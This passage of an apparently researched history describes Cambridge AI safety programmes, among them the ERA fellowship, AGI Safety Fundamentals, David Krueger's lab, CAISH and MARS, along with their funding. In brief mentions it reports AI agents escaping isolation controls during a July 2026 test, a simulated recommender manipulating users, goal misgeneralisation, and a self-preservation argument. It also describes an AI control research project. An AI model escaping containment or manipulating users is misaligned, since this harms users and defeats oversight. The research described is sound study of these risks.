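By 2025 ERA offered three subjects: technical AI safety, AI governance, and technical AI governance, which develops the tools needed to make AI rules work, such as ways to measure what a system can do. In 2026 it ran two rounds. The first lasted eight weeks, from February. A rejected applicant who commented on ERA's announcement had heard of more than 3,000 applications for 30 places. If that is right, there were nearly four times as many applications per place as in 2022. The second round lasted ten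 weeks, from July to September. ERA planned a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity alongside it, partly restoring a subject it had dropped.

The next fellowship starts on 18 January 2027. In its call for applications, ERA argued that the next two or three years could be critical, and pointed to an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation controls during a test. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a target of 30 to 35 fellows. They will receive £10,000 for ten weeks but must find their own housing.

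It is unclear which CSER and CFI staff still mentor ERA fellows. ERA named Beard as a mentor in 2023. Its 2024 mentors included Lorenzo Pacchiardi of CFI and Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher affiliated with CSER who also worked for ERA as a research manager. Another ERA research manager, Yulu Pi, was working on a CFI project at the time. No mentor from either centre is on record by name for a later year. A later version of ERA's home page names CFI as a partner but not CSER, and ERA's *Join the Team*, a recruitment document from autumn 2025, promises "strong ties" to the university without describing them. ERA's *About the Fellowship* lists the University of Cambridge among its mentors' institutions, along with the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

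ERA has supported more than 200 fellows across its programmes and names 27 alumni who work on risks from advanced AI. Three are at the UK AI Security Institute, others are at RAND, GovAI and Apollo Research, and none is listed at CSER or CFI. The list is a selection of successes, so it doesn't show how the typical fellow fared. ERA warned that an earlier set of six alumni profiles was not representative.

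## The AI safety course, David Krueger's group and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub

AGI Safety Fundamentals was EA Cambridge's own project, unlike the summer fellowship. It was an online reading and discussion course about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Richard Ngo wrote the curriculum and Dewi Erwan ran the programme. One cohort in 2021 had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators from around the world.

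### How the course worked

Participants read for eight weeks, beginning with an optional introduction to machine learning, and then had several weeks to work on their own project. The organisers put them into groups of four to six people with similar knowledge of the subject. Each group met its facilitator for an hour and a half a week to discuss the readings and an exercise. For the round that began in January 2022, facilitators were to receive $1,000 for two to three hours' work a week over eight weeks, or roughly $40 to $60 an hour. Anyone could apply, though the organisers expected people with technical backgrounds to get the most out of the course.

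The first half of the curriculum covered reasons to worry about AGI. One is that it is hard to write down a reward that captures what people want, which researchers call the outer alignment problem. Another is that a system trained on the right reward may still learn to pursue something else, the inner alignment problem. Participants also read Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would give a powerful system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources.

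The second half covered possible solutions. Some methods train AI on human behaviour or human feedback. Others, such as amplification, break a hard task into smaller ones that people can check. The Engineering Safe AI seminar had discussed amplification in 2018. In another method, debate, AI systems argue and a person judges. The course also included a week on AI governance, and in November 2021 the organisers released a separate governance curriculum.

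Participants influenced the readings. One participant in the first round had assumed that any AGI would pursue a goal, since engineers train AI systems on an objective. They dropped this assumption after reading an essay by Ngo. When Ngo published a revised curriculum, the participant pointed out that the required readings now took large-scale goals for granted. Ngo agreed and swapped in a report by Joe Carlsmith that discusses the question.

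The organisers did not credit any Cambridge lecturer or professor with designing or teaching the course, so any contribution from the university's academics is undocumented. The course later moved to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Jamie Bernardi, who ran AGI Safety Fundamentals for a time and co-founded BlueDot, has also mentored for ERA.

### Krueger's group in the Department of Engineering

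David Krueger became an assistant professor at the university in 2021, the year the course began. He joined the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, the machine learning group whose seminar room had hosted Engineering Safe AI. On his lab page, he said he was interested in any work, including work outside machine learning, that could reduce the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI. His own research group became known as the Krueger AI Safety Lab.

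Krueger looked for pleasant, talented people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem, then let them choose their own research directions instead of setting a single agenda for the group. At one point he had seven PhD students.

Two funders associated with effective altruism helped set up the group. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $200,000 for computing in February 2021. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger*, written later by the same grantmaking team, explains the decision. The group had fewer than two GPUs (the chips used to train neural networks) per member, and none was state of the art. The team also thought that a professor with a lab could train a steady supply of new safety researchers, and that one of Europe's first independent alignment groups could raise the subject's profile there. The team now describes the resulting publications as widely regarded as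 pioneering, though as a funder it has an interest in thinking so.

Open Philanthropy recommended a further $250,000 over four years for Krueger's research. It later gave £5,000 to Usman Anwar for work with Krueger. In its record of that grant, Open Philanthropy dated its support for Krueger to April 2021. It also funds Meridian, but a shared funder does not show that Krueger's group and EA Cambridge worked together.

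### What the group studied

Much of the group's work was about how AI systems fail. In *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Krueger and four co-authors showed that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one. This is the inner alignment problem from the course, and the paper demonstrated it in working systems. The lead author was Lauro Langosco, whom Open Philanthropy identifies as Krueger's PhD student.

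In another 2022 paper, Krueger, the PhD student Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and two others studied errors in the reward itself. Krueger summarised the result in an interview, the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023), saying that even an arbitrarily small error in a reward function could make the function unsafe to optimise. He also described an experiment in which a simulated content recommendation system was supposed to match content to users but manipulated them to make them more predictable. The Engineering Safe AI seminar had discussed a similar worry in 2019, when it read Krueger's earlier paper.

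Krueger was also a research affiliate of CSER, and members of his group wrote at least one paper with the university's existential risk researchers. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, which CSER lists, has 22 authors, including Krueger, Langosco and Krasheninnikov as well as John Burden, later co-director of AI:FAR. The paper identifies four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, meaning more able to act on plans that its designers did not intend.

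### Students who moved between the group and the community

Most of the documented moves involve ERA. Karim Abdel Sadek was an intern in Krueger's lab and an ERA fellow, according to ERA's *Our Fellows*. His ERA project was on reducing goal misgeneralisation, the subject of Langosco's paper, by changing a system's training environments. ERA's mentors included Anwar, by then a PhD student at Cambridge, and Fazl Barez, who was also affiliated with the lab. ERA had also named the lab itself as a collaborator on its 2024 fellowship.

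Bush took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge, then worked as a research assistant in Krueger's lab with Anwar and Stephen Chung. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had organised the old Engineering Safe AI seminar, supervised him on the MATS training programme. Bush is now a doctoral student at Oxford.

There is less evidence of direct contact between Krueger's group and EA Cambridge. There is no record of a named student belonging to both the group and the EA Cambridge committee, or of Krueger teaching on AGI Safety Fundamentals. In a 2023 advertisement for someone to run the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), a network of students and professionals, Erlebach singled out Krueger's lab as an example of Cambridge's strength in AI safety. The hub has also described full-time researchers at Cambridge as members, without naming them.

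### Krueger's departure

Krueger turned increasingly to policy and advocacy. In 2023 he initiated the Center for AI Safety's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and became a research director on the founding team of the government body now called the UK AI Security Institute. He left Cambridge in 2024 for the University of Montreal and Mila, a Quebec research institute where he had trained. In 2025 he was appointed to one of Canada's national research chairs in AI, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*.

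In 2025 Krueger founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. This followed from his view, already expressed at Cambridge, that researchers could keep improving alignment but probably would not make it reliable enough to remove the danger of extinction. People would therefore have to agree not to build or deploy some systems, which would need support well beyond the AI safety community. In its funding proposal, Evitable argued that an indefinite pause was feasible, for instance through an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. It acknowledged that its campaign could polarise the debate or damage the reputation of people working on AI safety.

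Krueger took leave from his Montreal post for 2026 and stopped accepting new students. That September he was still arguing that the AI industry's plans to slow down did not go far enough, as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time' if AI slowdown doesn't go far enough*.

Some of the group's work at Cambridge continued after Krueger left. Krasheninnikov, a student from the group, describes himself as a Cambridge PhD student working with both Krueger and Rich Turner. In 2025 the three published a paper showing that a language model's internal activations contain information about how recently the model learned something. There is no record of anyone taking over the group as a whole.

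### The Cambridge AI Safety Hub

CAISH began in September 2022. For most of its first year, Hannah Erlebach was its only full-time organiser. It ran reading groups based on the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, two machine learning bootcamps and a research programme of supervised group projects. Members could use the Meridian Office. When Erlebach stepped down in summer 2023, she directed potential successors to an Open Philanthropy fellowship that would pay for the job.

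EA Cambridge's company, Cambridge Effective Altruism, had received £21,200 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme lasting several weeks that would pair students with experienced supervisors. The programme is very similar to the research programme that Erlebach described and may be the same one, but neither document links the two.

By February 2025 the hub's tie to EA Cambridge was contractual. Harrison, a co-director of the hub, told applicants for a leadership job that Meridian Impact CIC would employ them and that Meridian's team provided operational support. CAISH's staff therefore work for EA Cambridge's renamed company, which is much stronger evidence of a link than a shared office.

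The job paid about £45,000 to £56,000 a year. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) had two full-time staff and wanted a third, according to its *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*. Harrison told applicants that they would be almost entirely free to run whichever programme they thought would do the most good. He also argued that organisers can often shape the field more than individual researchers do, partly because organisers choose which researchers become mentors.

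Open Philanthropy pays for much of this, but the size of its grant is unclear. Its original record lists £164,884, or about $209,765. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub*, updated in May 2025, lists £298,384, or about $589,903, which would make a pound worth almost two dollars. Most likely, £298,384 was an addition to the first award and the dollar figure is the total for both. At the original exchange rate, the two awards come to about $589,000, very close to the listed total. If so, CAISH received about £463,000 altogether for salaries, events, fellowships, retreats and other expenses.

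### From introductory workshops to research

In early 2025 CAISH's introductory course was the six-week AI Safety Fast-Track. It was open to students, academics and working professionals, and CAISH sometimes paid for travel from London. Participants started with up to three workshops on the basic ideas. Those who did the assignments well enough could move on to specialised sessions on subjects such as reverse-engineering neural networks or restricting the sale of computer chips, and had to attend at least four to finish. In the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*, the organisers asked for three to five hours a week, much less than a research project takes. The hub also held paper discussions with guests from DeepMind and the university, according to its listing with Cambridge SU, the students' union.

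People who wanted to do research could apply to MARS, originally short for Mentorship for Alignment Research Students. Participants spend a week together in person and then work remotely with a mentor for two or three months. They are volunteers, and in the round that began in July 2025 they worked eight to 15 or more hours a week. CAISH covered their travel and accommodation for the first week. It offered mentors $30 an hour and let them choose whom to work with. Mentors for the early rounds came from Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, among other places. Participants had published at major machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML.

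A fourth round ran from December 2025 to February 2026, according to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*. The fifth ran from July to October 2026. By then teams of two to four people also got a research manager, at least $2,000 for computing and a subscription to Anthropic's Claude.

The fifth round's projects were fairly technical. Dollman (2026), a co-director of CAISH, described several in *Summer research fellowship for computer science students*, an invitation to American students. James Lucassen of Redwood Research offered a project on AI control, the attempt to get useful work safely out of a model that might be working against its users. The team would build and test rules for when to hand a task to a more trusted model. Rhea Karty and Jacob Davis, listed under ERA and LASR Labs, wanted to know whether adjusting a model's internal activations to make it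 more honest or confident works the same way whatever character the model is playing. Shivam Raval and Luiza Corpaci, listed under Harvard and the chipmaker AMD, proposed ways to detect when a model mistranslates a mathematical statement into formal language.

By then MARS, CAISH's main research programme, was no longer confined to Cambridge. The in-person week of the fifth round took place in Oxford, so a student could complete the programme without going to Cambridge. CAISH also advertised more than 20 projects through the Oxford Mathematical Institute, including one that used category theory.

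### The language model course and Meridian's researchers

Meridian produced the 16-lecture course "Language Models and Intelligent Agentic Systems" in partnership with the university's Centre for Data-Driven Discovery (C2D3). The lectures took place in the Department of Engineering on Tuesdays and Thursdays at 5 pm, starting on 14 October 2025.

The first three lectures covered how language models predict text, the transformer architecture that most of them use, and scaling laws. The next four explained how developers turn a model into an agent that can carry out long tasks, including by reinforcement learning. Later lectures covered safety and security. Students needed some background in machine learning or statistics, according to Meridian's *Language Models and Intelligent Agentic Systems Course*. C2D3's *Language Models and Intelligent Agentic Systems* says the organisers hoped to help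 researchers make better use of language models and to get more people working on the risks.

This documented partnership between a university centre and Meridian is stronger evidence of cooperation than the use of a lecture room would be. However, C2D3 is not one of the existential risk centres, and it is unclear how much of the teaching its academics did. Meridian's *LM&IAS Resources Landing Page* names the people who kept the course notes only as "Lennie and Jason". Recordings of the lectures are online.

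That term, Meridian also advertised AI safety talks by researchers with Cambridge affiliations. Chris Schnabl spoke on proving that a safety test was run as claimed, and Leon Staufer on an index of AI agents. The UK AI Forum, a separate organisation, hosted the talks.

Meridian has begun to give independent researchers some of the support a university would. In April 2025, Meridian and CAISH ran a week-long event in Cambridge for people who had finished a training programme and wanted to turn an idea into a funding proposal, particularly for Open Philanthropy. Meridian now also offers residencies of three to 12 months, with a workspace and some research management (*Visiting Researcher*). According to *AI Safety Research Accelerator*, Meridian would act as fiscal sponsor for the 2026 event, so researchers could receive grants without belonging to a university or a non-profit.
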